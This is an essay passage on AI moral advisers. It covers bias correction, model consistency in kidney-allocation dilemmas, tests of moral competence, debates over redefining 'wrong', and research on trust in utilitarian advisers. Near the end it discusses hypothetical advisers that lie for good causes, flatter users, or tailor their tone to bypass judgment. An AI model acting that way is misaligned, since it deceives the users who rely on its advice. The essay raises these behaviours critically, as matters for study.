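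Dentella and colleagues object that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. They contrast cognitive biases with social stereotypes, such as a model's tendency to describe philosophers as men. Most people agree that developers should reduce stereotypes, which they can do partly by balancing the training data. But to correct a cognitive bias, somebody has to decide what the right answer is. In the paper's example, a driverless car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit only one. A car with a bias towards inaction will go straight on. Correcting the bias means making it turn, which a deontologist may think is worse. A correction can also go too far, as when reasoning made the models in Lee and colleagues' study intervene too often.

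They think developers could either remove all cognitive biases or keep those that work well in practice. Whether a bias works well varies with the situation and the group of people, and to judge it, someone has to decide which outcome is desirable.

Leaving a bias alone isn't neutral either, and the objection is stronger against some corrections than others. Dentella and colleagues suggest that a framing effect can be useful. A doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the alternatives are worse, which reassures a frightened patient. But an adviser could give the patient both the survival and death rates and tell her that the alternatives are worse, and she would lose nothing she needed. No missing fact would settle the argument about the pedestrians in the same way.

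A company can also build a model that favours a moral theory the company never chose. Chiu et al. (2026), in *MoReBench*, tested how well models reason under five major ethical theories and found them partial to some, including Kant's deontology and Bentham's act utilitarianism. Chiu et al. suspect this partiality is a side effect of popular training methods.

### Too sure about a kidney

A judge can also be worse than people by being more certain than the case allows. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared nine existing models with people. In one experiment, each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney, and gave their ages, how much they drank, and how many people depended on them. Each model answered all 14 questions 60 times. On average across the questions, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with between 0.24% and 6.19% for the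 eight models with published figures.

When flipping a coin was added as a third option, people used it regularly, whichever patients they were comparing. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it less often than people, and the other models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", affected one or two models, but they still rarely chose it.

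The models also weighed fewer factors at once than people did. People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Both versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A judge like this is consistent and would pass any test that changed only the wording, but it ignores facts that most people think should count.

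Human hesitation is not always wise either. Hadi Hosseini, who led *Who Gets the Kidney?*, suggested that people often express indecision "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". If so, some of their coin-flipping is similar to omission bias, a way of avoiding blame for the patient who dies. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, since one person who answered the same question 60 times might be fairly consistent too. The researchers reply that a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so patients would experience that consistency. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the participants had no medical training, so neither group's choices show what transplant doctors should do.

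The disagreement among people is still useful information. If one person in six would give the kidney to the other patient, an adviser can recommend the first patient and mention the minority view and their reason for it. That helps a doctor more than a coin flip would, and the adviser needs no human bias to do it. The researchers similarly recommend displaying several plausible recommendations and how common each is.

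The adviser would still need to identify the hard cases, and training on human decisions did not teach the models to do this well. After fine-tuning, the models did flip coins, but in more than 60% of the cases where they flipped, the person whose decision they were predicting had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

### The same mistake in every hospital

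A surgeon who gives too little weight to a patient's children makes that mistake only with her own patients. When two patients differed only in how many people depended on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer, whereas most people chose the other. If every hospital consulted that model, a mother of two would be passed over for a childless patient everywhere, while human judges would choose her in most places.

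Different people's mistakes can also cancel out when they decide together. Suppose three doctors on a committee are each wrong in 20% of hard cases, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The committee of three doctors is wrong in about 10% of cases. An AI judge that is wrong in 15% of cases is more accurate than any one of the doctors, but if all three follow its advice, the committee will be wrong in 15% of cases too.

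This argument justifies less of human judgment than it seems to. Mistakes cancel only if they differ, and many people share the tendencies that psychologists have measured. If all three doctors lean towards doing nothing, a vote will not remove the lean. Human variety guards against new mistakes that a model might introduce, but it is no reason to keep mistakes that nearly everyone already makes. A single model is also easier to correct than a million people once somebody has noticed the fault, although people who all rely on the same model are less likely to notice it.

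Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser might avoid the problem because it would take on each user's values, but this is hard to do at present. When the kidney researchers gave models a few examples of one person's choices, the models could not reliably predict that person's other choices. A hospital could instead consult several models with different priorities, such as DeepSeek and Llama. But on the questions that most divided people, models tended to depart from the majority in similar ways, giving more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and less to how long a patient had been waiting.

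### Testing whether a judge responds to the right things

A developer who wants a judge that is better than people cannot measure success by how often it agrees with them. Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed another measure in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they distinguish moral *performance*, or producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, or producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

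A model can answer moral questions well without moral competence because its training data includes the famous dilemmas and much of what people have written about them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that no model has seen, including one about artificial insemination in which, by the magazine's account, a father becomes his own half-brother.

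They also want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details of each question. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but a competent judge should usually accept a lie that hides her surprise party, and its answer shouldn't depend on whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should change the format too, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question when asked to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

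Early results from tests of this kind are mixed. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that several models were worse than people at picking out the morally relevant features of a case from among irrelevant details. The answers are also hard to mark on a large scale. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) says that using one language model to grade another's answers "amounts to having the students mark each other's homework". It proposes checking instead whether the features a model identifies stay the same when only unimportant details change.

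Testing for competence would catch the faults that worry critics of the corrected judge, such as a fixation on drinking. It would also pass a judge that disagreed with most people for good reasons. But whoever writes the test has to decide in advance which details are relevant. This is easy for surprise parties and days of the week. It is harder to decide whether it matters that the doctor causes a death rather than allowing it, and a test that treated this as irrelevant would mark a deontologist as incompetent. Haas and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty, which they call the problem of pluralism, and suggest that different cultures may need different tests.

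### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other, much as Rawls recommended. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but when it acts, it should normally respect the norms that most people share and treat a serious conflict with them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is close to Hare's two levels of moral thinking, and it suggests that Anthropic does not think Claude reasons well enough to do without ordinary moral intuitions, as Hare's archangel could.

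The constitution does not always defer to common opinion. Many people think it is kind to tell a friend that you love a present you dislike, but Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than that. Of the three policies open to designers, this comes closest to keeping principles and dropping biases. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi approves of the stricter honesty but doubts the wisdom of relying on a blend of everybody's intuitions. He thinks the blend would be better than most alternatives but not good enough when the stakes are very high, because common intuitions are sometimes badly wrong.

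OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on fairly describing the significant views on a disputed question. This is closest to the policy of reproducing human judgment, though it reproduces the range of opinion rather than the majority's verdict. It would help the doctor who has one kidney to give to one of two patients and needs to know that reasonable people disagree. It would be less help to the son who has to decide about his mother's operation by tomorrow morning and has already heard both sides from his sisters.

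## Whether correcting moral judgment far enough changes its subject

When the son asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to cancel his mother's operation, he means roughly what his sisters mean by "wrong". A company could correct its model's judgments so thoroughly that the model used the word for something else, and its answer might then be true but not answer his question. Philosophers call this changing the subject. If correcting a model can change the subject, a developer can remove only so many human tendencies before the AI stops being a moral judge, even if each tendency looked like a mistake.

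### Replacing a concept

The best-known version of the charge comes from a dispute about scientific language. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, a method he called explication. His standard example was replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature", which depends on a thermometer (Pinder 2018, *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*). Carnap wanted the new concept to serve in most cases where people had used the old one, and to be exact, simple and useful for stating general laws.

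P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that a new concept doesn't solve problems about the old one. He compared replacing a concept to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't be both, but neither of them seems to be mistaken. If everyone talks about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because at least one of them has misjudged the temperature. But this doesn't explain why neither seemed mistaken about the warmth.

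Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, and nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a better tool to cut thin slices. Patrick Maher answered that the bacteriologist never wanted to know how to use a pocketknife. People who ask for moral advice often want to understand the ordinary concept. Suppose a woman knows that hiding something from her sister made everyone happier, but still fears that she wronged her. If a developer has defined "wrong" as "producing less well-being than some other option", the judge will tell her that she did nothing wrong on the grounds that everyone is happier, a fact she already knew.

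On Pinder's reading, Strawson's complaint applies only when the new concept replaces the old one, so it wouldn't apply to a judge that reported the effects on well-being and also kept using "wrong" in the ordinary way. The complaint doesn't settle how far a concept can change before it counts as a different one.

### Common beliefs as the source of meaning

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, argue that moral words get their meanings from a network of common beliefs, which they call folk morality. Some of these beliefs are about which acts are right or wrong, such as that killing is typically wrong. Others connect moral ideas with one another, such as that doing what is best is always permissible. The rest link moral judgment to behaviour, such as that people who think they ought to give up meat tend to do so.

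To define "wrong", they would write all these beliefs as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable. A toy version with three beliefs goes like this:

There are properties *W* and *P* such that killing typically has *W*, no act has both *W* and *P*, and people tend to avoid acts they believe have *W*.

Here *W* stands where "wrong" stood, and *P* where "permissible" stood. If T(*W*, *P*) is short for the three conditions, then an act *y* is wrong if and only if

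∃*W* ∃*P* [T(*W*, *P*) and *y* has *W*]

An act is wrong if it has whatever property fits the place of "wrong" in the network of moral beliefs. Three beliefs are far too few to pick out one property, but Jackson and Pettit hope that the whole network can.

The theory allows a lot of correction. Jackson and Pettit know that common moral beliefs contain prejudices and contradictions, so they tie the meanings of moral words to "mature" folk morality, the beliefs people would settle on after thinking everything through. If utilitarians could persuade people, on careful reflection, that punishing the innocent is sometimes right and that the rest of their theory is equally acceptable, they would have won the argument. If they can't, the meanings of moral words imply that utilitarianism is false.

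Jackson and Pettit also admit that reflection may lead people to several moralities instead of one. If so, some moral disputes would be merely verbal, and an AI judge and a user could have one without noticing.

### Commitments that a concept cannot lose

In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) uses translation to distinguish correcting a concept from replacing it. Chemists once believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose we met people who used the word "schmogiston" similarly to explain burning, but who denied that it was stored in things, that burning released it, or that soot was made of it. We would conclude that they were not talking about phlogiston. Joyce calls a belief non-negotiable if its absence would make us reject the translation.

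Joyce's main example is the Polynesian idea of *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness involving pollution that can pass from objects to people by touch and be removed by washing rituals. European visitors had no word for this. But if the islanders had differed only in what they forbade, allowing public nudity but not burial of the dead, the Europeans could have translated *tapu* as "morally forbidden" and disagreed about what was forbidden. A judge could therefore reverse many common verdicts and still pass Joyce's test.

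Joyce thinks moral language cannot lose its claim to bind people whatever they happen to want. Prinzing's *Metaethical Revisionism* retells Joyce's story of Celadus, a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, but Celadus has no real reason to obey them. Moral rules are supposed to bind even people who don't care about them. Joyce believes that nothing has this kind of authority and that ordinary moral judgments are therefore systematically mistaken. He also rejects redefining moral words to claim less, because he thinks this would leave them without a purpose.

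Oddly, this means that an AI judge giving Baron's modest advice, which tells people what to do *if* they care about results, would not be talking about morality, even if its advice always matched common opinion. A judge that ordered the son to give his savings to strangers, whether or not he cared about them, would still be talking about morality.

Prinzing thinks that moral concepts can change more than this. He imagines Ivan, who believes that moral facts depend on God's commands and then loses his faith. At first Ivan concludes that there are no moral facts. Later he decides that he was wrong only about what they depend on, and he keeps using the same moral words. That seems reasonable, and Prinzing argues that a concept can survive such changes if it keeps its function. According to Jackson and Pettit, moral thinking is useful because people who live together need acceptable ways to settle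 conflicts between their interests. A corrected judge that could still help people settle these conflicts acceptably would have a good claim to be a moral judge.

### Judging from outside human life

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out Bernard Williams's worry about correcting moral judgment in "The Human Prejudice", an essay that defends giving human beings special consideration because they are human. Williams thought that nothing matters to the universe, so people can judge only from a human point of view. He imagined an impartial observer who took on everyone's suffering at once, and expected that anyone guided by this observer would want to destroy the planet. He also imagined wiser aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without human prejudices, or without humans. He thought people could resist the aliens out of loyalty to their species, but someone who had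 given up that loyalty might have no reason to.

Julian Savulescu, who helped to propose the artificial moral adviser, replied that racists could appeal to loyalty in the same way. He added that someone can reject special concern for humans without taking a cosmic point of view, by appealing to things humans value or to the badness of suffering. Grau defends Williams but grants that he has no real argument against a person who values minds and not humanity as such. Williams could only tell her that her values have no firmer foundation than his.

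A judge that stops giving weight to family or species may still have a human point of view, because it may have kept one human concern, the wish to prevent suffering, and dropped others. This weakens Williams's essay as an argument that such a judge has changed the subject. But the essay still gives people a good reason to doubt the judge if it claims that its verdicts come from a source higher than human concerns.

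### Corrections that kept the subject

Science has often corrected common beliefs without changing the subject. Most people once thought that a moving cart stops because nothing is pushing it. Newton explained that friction stops it, and he was still talking about carts and motion. Scientists once thought that atoms were indivisible. When somebody split one, they gave up that part of the concept but continued to believe in atoms, which Jackson and Pettit think was sensible.

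But the same history includes phlogiston, which chemists abandoned because too little of the old theory survived. The difference can't be that both sides could point to the same thing, since, as Joyce notes, believers in phlogiston could point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping.

Slavery is a closer comparison, because abolitionists had to change a moral belief. For much of history, most free people accepted slavery. When abolitionists called it wrong, slave owners understood them well enough to be furious, which would be strange if the abolitionists had only been using "wrong" in a new sense. British abolitionists wore medallions that asked "Am I not a man and a brother?", which appealed to what owners already believed about how to treat men and brothers. The abolitionists used most of common morality to overturn one part of it. It would be more drastic for an AI judge to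 reject most of common morality on the basis of a single principle, that everyone's well-being counts equally.

The American philosopher Peter Railton defended deliberate redefinition in the 1980s. He thought a *reforming definition* doesn't have to match what people now mean by a word, as long as it keeps enough of what makes the word useful to them. He proposed, roughly, that an act is right if people would rationally approve of it with full information and everyone's interests counted equally. Railton accepted that a revision could go so far that it would be clearer to say people had abandoned the concept.

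In a 2018 book, the philosopher Herman Cappelen argued that people can stay on the same topic while a word's meaning shifts. A woman might have said in 1950 that marriage is hard work, and her granddaughter, who is married to a woman, might say so today. Most people would say the two women had said the same thing, although "marriage" now covers couples that it didn't cover in 1950. Cappelen's view explains why a large reform can feel like a continuation of the same argument, but it doesn't give a precise test for when the topic has changed.

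### Disagreement between planets

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ, so a visitor from Earth who says that water is H₂O doesn't contradict them.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue that moral words don't work like "water". Suppose all humans would accept a consequentialist theory after ideal reflection, and equally sophisticated Martians would accept a deontological one. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things. But if humans and Martians met, traded and lived together, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about what was right. In an earlier version, called Moral Twin Earth, the other group lives on a planet much like ours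 and uses the same words.

They also give the real example of Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who disagreed about whether government spending on welfare was morally permissible. Both had thought hard about it, and it seems unlikely that more reflection would have led them to agree. Hardly anyone would conclude that the two men meant different things by "permissible".

This argument relies on intuitions about when people are disagreeing, which critics may not share. But Horgan and Timmons also identify a difficulty for any theory that builds meaning out of common beliefs. The beliefs that nobody disputes, such as that people ought not to do what is wrong, are too few to determine which acts are wrong. If only those beliefs fix the meaning of "wrong", an extremely revisionary judge is still talking about morality, and the meaning of the word doesn't show that its verdicts are false.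 If the theory adds enough beliefs to show that they are false, people with moral views as different as Putnam's and Nozick's may turn out to mean different things by "wrong". A critic also can't claim both that the judge has stopped talking about morality and that its moral verdict is mistaken, because in the first case it hasn't given a moral verdict.

### Three judges

Three imaginary AI judges show where the charge of changing the subject applies. The steady judge gives ordinary moral verdicts but ignores the wording and order of cases. The harm judge does the same and also ignores the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The totals judge goes further and gives no independent weight to special duties, desert or concern for particular people, so it mostly adds up well-being.

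Poison has got into a town's water, and everyone who drank it will die without an antidote. Some people need a full dose and others only half. Elena asks the judges three questions.

| Elena's question | Steady judge | Harm judge | Totals judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I take a stranger's only dose, which he needs, to save two other strangers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May I keep my own dose for my father, when it could save two strangers? | Yes | Yes | No |
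| Two people need the last dose. Does it matter that one of them deliberately poisoned the water? | Yes | Yes | Only if it affects what happens later |

None of the theories implies that a judge with steady verdicts has changed the subject. Jackson and Pettit expect people to discard contradictory reactions to trolley cases as their morality matures, and nobody thinks the meaning of "wrong" depends on the order in which people read about cases.

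The harm judge has dropped only one belief, that killing is worse than letting die, though many people will be shocked that it lets Elena take a man's medicine and leave him to die. James Rachels disputed the same belief in ordinary English, using his two drownings, without confusing his readers. Strawson's complaint would apply if the developer had simply defined "wrong" as "leading to more harm", because Elena could then no longer use "wrong" to ask whether killing is worse than letting die. She could still dispute the verdict if the judge had reached it by argument.

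The theories disagree about whether the totals judge has changed the subject. Under Joyce's test, it hasn't, as long as it holds that Elena must give up the dose whatever she wants. Horgan and Timmons would expect her to argue with the judge, as a human would with a Martian. Railton's definition is close to the judge's own standard. For Jackson and Pettit, the answer depends on whether people would still think, after full reflection, that Elena may save her father. If they would, the judge is either mistaken about what is wrong or using "wrong" in a different sense.

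The strongest reason to think the totals judge has changed the subject is how it treats the aftermath of a wrong act. Suppose Elena promised her spare dose to a neighbour and then gave it to somebody else for no good reason. Ordinarily she would owe the neighbour an apology, and he could resent or forgive her. The totals judge doesn't recognise any debt to him in particular, and recommends an apology only if it would do some good. It uses "wrong" without any connection to wronging somebody, which looks more like a change in the concept than a new opinion about which acts are wrong. But this isn't conclusive, because John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person should suffer for it somehow, if only in his own conscience. A totals judge that followed Mill could keep guilt and blame because they do good.

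### An objection to the judge or to its words

If the totals judge has changed the subject, the developer can fix this by changing the judge's vocabulary. Instead of telling Elena that it would be wrong to keep the dose for her father, the judge could tell her that two people would die instead of one, which doesn't misuse any moral word. She could complain that it hadn't answered her question, but she would still have to decide what to do with the dose. Even if the judge means something else by "wrong", it doesn't follow that the two deaths matter less than her father's.

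If the totals judge hasn't changed the subject, its critics have to show that its verdict is mistaken. That would be a more serious objection, because changing the judge's vocabulary wouldn't improve its advice. The critics would have to defend special obligations with the kind of reasons that Scheffler and Goodin give, rather than by appealing to the meaning of "wrong".

Either way, the totals judge shouldn't answer Elena's second question with a bare "no". She would probably take it to mean that she would have reason to feel guilty and that the strangers' families could rightly blame her. The judge may mean neither. It should tell her that giving up the dose would save one more life, and that it has given no weight to the man who would die being her father.

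## Public trust in advisers who reject common moral intuitions

If a judge honestly tells Elena that it has given no weight to her father, she may well stop listening to it. People assess an adviser's character as well as its advice, and psychologists have measured how much they trust people, leaders and machines that reject common moral intuitions. A company that offers moral advice has a reason to care about the results whether or not the intuitions are right.

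### People who would push the man

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told 195 Americans how two other people had answered the footbridge case. One approved of pushing the man because it is better to save five lives than one. The other objected that killing people is just wrong. Participants rated the objector as considerably more moral and trustworthy.

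People can say they trust someone without risking anything, so the researchers also had people play a trust game. Each participant received a small sum and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers multiplied the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return, so participants gained only if the partner returned more than they had sent. In a version with real money, 144 participants each learned how one partner had answered the footbridge case. On average, they sent 59% of their money to partners who objected to pushing the man and 40% to partners who approved.

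Participants did not distrust utilitarian answers in every case. In an experiment with 740 people, participants gave about as much to partners who would turn the switch as to partners who wouldn't, and 64% of those who had read the switch case preferred to play with someone who would turn it. In another case, a trapped soldier whom the enemy will torture to death begs his commander to kill him or, in a different version, not to. The 454 participants generally had more trust in people whose verdict matched the soldier's wish. Quinn's idea that people have a say over their own bodies fits this result better than a simple rule against killing.

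FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records a successful replication of the main result in 2017. However, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, pointed out that in nearly all the dilemmas used so far, the utilitarian had approved of acting, so people might have distrusted the action rather than the theory. Their 930 North American participants each played trust games with eight partners, who had answered different versions of one dilemma, including some in which the harm came from inaction. The details of the dilemma made some difference, but the participants' own views mattered much more, with deontologists and utilitarians each trusting partners who shared their view.

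Everett and colleagues had found that people who approved of pushing the man usually trusted both partners about equally. But fewer than a third of their participants approved, so a modest preference for the partner who shared their view would have been hard to detect.

### Friends and leaders

One way to depart from common morality is to accept the sacrifice of one person for others, and another is to count everyone's welfare equally, even when that means neglecting someone close to you. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies, with 2,086 people in all, that tested the two separately. According to *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), people thought that someone who put the greater good before personal obligations would make a worse friend but a better political leader.

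A much larger experiment, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and others, 2021), tested this with 23,929 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. One dilemma was whether a government may force people to carry tracing devices to slow the virus. Another was whether a country should give medicine to its own citizens first or send it wherever in the world it would do the most good. Participants had less trust in leaders who accepted harming some people to benefit others, but more trust in leaders who wanted to send the medicine where it would do the most good.

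The public therefore does not uniformly favor partiality. If a health minister puts her own country's patients first only because she expects voters to trust her more for it, she may be mistaken.

### Human and artificial advisers

Myers and Everett ran four studies on trust in advisers, with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with it, or redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Each participant saw recommendations from two advisers, either both human or both artificial. One appealed to the greater good and the other to the duty not to kill.

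Participants trusted the artificial advisers less than the human ones, although both gave the same advice for the same reasons, and they said they would blame a person more for following an artificial adviser. They trusted the utilitarian adviser less in cases like the baby one, where the victim's death is the means of saving the others. They trusted it more in cases like the gas one, where 70% of them favoured the utilitarian option.

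Agreement with the adviser explains much of this. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, people still trusted the utilitarian slightly less in both kinds of case, but the standardised effect of the advice was only 0.09, compared with 0.58 for agreement in the first kind of case and 0.48 in the second. Training a model to win as much trust as possible would therefore be unlikely to produce a firm deontologist, because the model would win more trust by agreeing with each user.

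The second study, with 1,030 people, added questions about impartial concern. In one, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and stuck at home after an operation. Only 22% of participants took the impartial side on such questions, while 45% accepted killing one person to save more. Participants trusted the impartial adviser less than the one who spoke of special duties, but this gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the adviser. The trust gap over killing remained, and it was larger for human advisers than for artificial ones. Perhaps participants judged the artificial adviser more leniently, since they were more surprised when it did not give utilitarian advice.

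Impartial concern raised trust in leaders but lowered it in advisers. This makes sense because a leader decides on behalf of a whole country, while the adviser is talking to Janet about her own mother. An adviser can be impartial, like the second judge in the flood case, and still tell a daughter to stay at home.

The last two studies tested whether people trust advisers who change their verdicts when the facts change. The larger study, with 377 participants, used a case in which a gunman says he will blow up an office unless an employee kills a colleague. Participants saw how four advisers answered three versions of the case. The table gives each adviser's verdicts on whether the employee should kill the colleague.

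| Adviser | A man could save 5 | A woman could save 5 | A man could save 1,000 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No | Highest |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes | In between |
| Always approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | In between |
| Responds to the employee's sex | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

Participants agreed about equally with the adviser that always refused and the one that changed its answer with the numbers, but they had more trust in the one that always refused. 48.5% of participants picked the adviser that always approved as the most likely to be an AI. The kind of change that Haas and colleagues want to reward in a model therefore somewhat reduced trust in the adviser.

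All the advisers in these studies were imaginary, and nobody had to act on their advice. Participants' average trust in the machine advisers was above the midpoint of the scale.

### Advice that people like when they read it

People seem more favourable to chatbot advisers when they read what a real chatbot has written. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a human expert's. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes a similar study, in which Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton business school compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Participants who didn't know which was which preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. In a further study, people who had been reluctant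 to take a chatbot's advice became more willing as they saw how good its reasoning was.

*A moral Turing test* found that its 230 participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from an AI, whether or not they did. But in the hardest dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the answers that AI models had actually written. They seem to have preferred the AI answers while believing that people wrote them.

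But participants had guessed the source themselves, so some may have disliked an answer first and then decided that a machine wrote it. Words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest a calculation of costs and benefits, made disagreement more likely. If people expected a machine to count lives, they were wrong about these two models, which were no more utilitarian than the human participants. Myers and Everett randomly assigned participants to read about a human or an artificial adviser, so their results are better evidence that the label itself lowers trust.

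None of this shows how people would treat an adviser that rejected common intuitions. Terwiesch says that Appiah attributed the chatbot's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If that is right, we should expect most readers to like its advice. The totals judge is far from any cultural average, so people may not like its advice even if it is well written.

### What distrust is evidence of

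If most people distrust an adviser who would push the man, their distrust adds little evidence that pushing him is wrong, because it comes largely from the intuition that pushing him is wrong. Distrust also depends on more than whether people think the advice is wrong. In the office study, participants trusted one adviser more than another even though they agreed equally with both advisers' verdicts.

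Distrust may be better evidence about character. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman, speaking from a consequentialist's point of view, said that under some circumstances he might decide to break the rule in his dealings with you. That is a sensible reason to be careful in choosing a business partner. It also applies to an adviser that only talks, because a strict utilitarian would lie to you whenever lying did more good. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that it could sometimes be right to recommend privately what it would be wrong to defend in public. An adviser that thought Janet should build houses might exaggerate how many families she would help, or tell her that her mother would be fine.

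A developer building something like the totals judge could address this worry by making honesty a fixed rule that the judge may not reconsider in each conversation. Hare's argument gives even a utilitarian a reason to do this, because an adviser that lies for good causes will sometimes be wrong about which causes are good, and nobody could rely on anything it said. It is unclear whether participants in these experiments reasoned this way. Everett and colleagues stress that they measured how trustworthy people seemed, and don't know whether people who refuse to push the man really are more trustworthy.

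Some distrust may be a bias. If people trust someone less merely because he approved of acting rather than doing nothing, the trust game is indirectly measuring omission bias. It is harder to say whether the lower trust in machines is a bias. Preferring a human adviser is reasonable when nobody knows the machine's record, and Myers and Everett's participants thought that good advice from an AI was more likely to be a fluke. If they still preferred the human after seeing that the machine's record was as good, they would need a better reason for that preference.

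### Distrust as a cost

Even mistaken distrust has consequences. Everett, Colombatto and Awad cite evidence that people who trust health authorities are more likely to follow their recommendations, including on vaccination. Take the earlier example of a vaccine that prevents all 10 deaths from a disease in every 10,000 children but causes 6. A weaker vaccine kills nobody but prevents only 3 of the 10 deaths. If 40% of parents would accept the first vaccine and 90% would accept the second, then for every 10,000 children:

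First vaccine: 4,000 × 4/10,000 = 1.6 lives saved

Second vaccine: 9,000 × 3/10,000 = 2.7 lives saved

A government that can offer only one of them should offer the second, at least until it can persuade more parents. An adviser can say so without pretending that the parents are right, because their reluctance affects how many children will live.

A mother who asks which vaccine is safer for her own child should be told that it is the first, which carries a 6 in 10,000 risk of death, compared with 7 in 10,000 for the second. Other parents' reluctance to use the first vaccine doesn't change her child's risk, so an adviser that recommended the second as safer would be misleading her to avoid an awkward conversation.

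### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Myers and Everett distinguish being trusted from being trustworthy. People trust an adviser when they are willing to rely on it, but the adviser is trustworthy only if it deserves that reliance by being honest and giving good advice. People trust a charming swindler, for example, but may distrust a doctor who gives them good advice to stop drinking. Impressive reasoning doesn't guarantee that an adviser is trustworthy. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett discuss the view that a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be more moral.

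Suppose a trustworthy adviser concludes that Janet should go and build the houses, though most people would tell her to stay with her mother. It could tell her to stay, set out both views and leave the choice to her, or give its own view and its reasons.

An adviser can honestly tell her that most people would stay. It may also think that it has probably made a mistake when it disagrees with nearly everyone, and change its mind, much as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do before it acts. But if it has taken that possibility into account and still thinks she should go, it would be lying if it told her she ought to stay.

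Presenting both views is usually better, especially when Janet wants help with thinking and hasn't asked for a verdict. She knows things the adviser doesn't, such as how her mother sounds on the phone. But an adviser that believes one side is much stronger misleads her if it describes the two as evenly matched. If she asks what it thinks and it gives another balanced summary, it is evading her question.

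In that case the adviser should tell Janet that it thinks she should go, explain why, and say how sure it is. It should also tell her that most people would disagree, and give their best reason, which is that her mother has a claim on her that strangers don't. Janet may trust it less afterwards, but she will have what she needs to reject its advice, and she will know that it doesn't simply tell her what she wants to hear.

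Artificial advisers who accepted killing lost less trust than human advisers who did, which suggests that this kind of openness may reduce trust in a machine less than in a person. Myers and Everett think an artificial adviser could usefully raise options that people are reluctant to mention. A member of a hospital committee, for example, may not want to be the one who proposes closing a small, much-loved ward to pay for a treatment that would save more patients elsewhere. A machine could propose it, and the committee could still reject it.

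### Tailoring advice to win trust

Myers and Everett worry that developers who know about these results might choose non-utilitarian advice because people will accept it more readily, even where it is worse. They want artificial advisers to help people make better decisions, not to be "AI-powered sycophants".

A user who asks for moral advice assumes that somebody has tried to get the answer right. If a company chose the answer because it sells, the user has a false impression, even if the model was trained to hold popular views and sincerely states them as its own. The company would have a better defence if it chose common views because it thought they were more likely to be correct, as a deontologist would, or because it didn't trust its model's reasoning enough to depart from them. It could publish those reasons, but it would be much less willing to publish that it had picked the morality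 its customers liked best.

The objection is weaker against tailoring how advice is given. A doctor who chooses gentle words for a frightened patient hasn't deceived him if he leaves knowing what is wrong with him. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports research in which people thought a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In severe cases they judged a competent-sounding one more capable of moral judgment, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice. An adviser may use such findings to make itself understood, but a model that learned to sound competent only when its advice was unpopular would be using them to bypass people's judgment.

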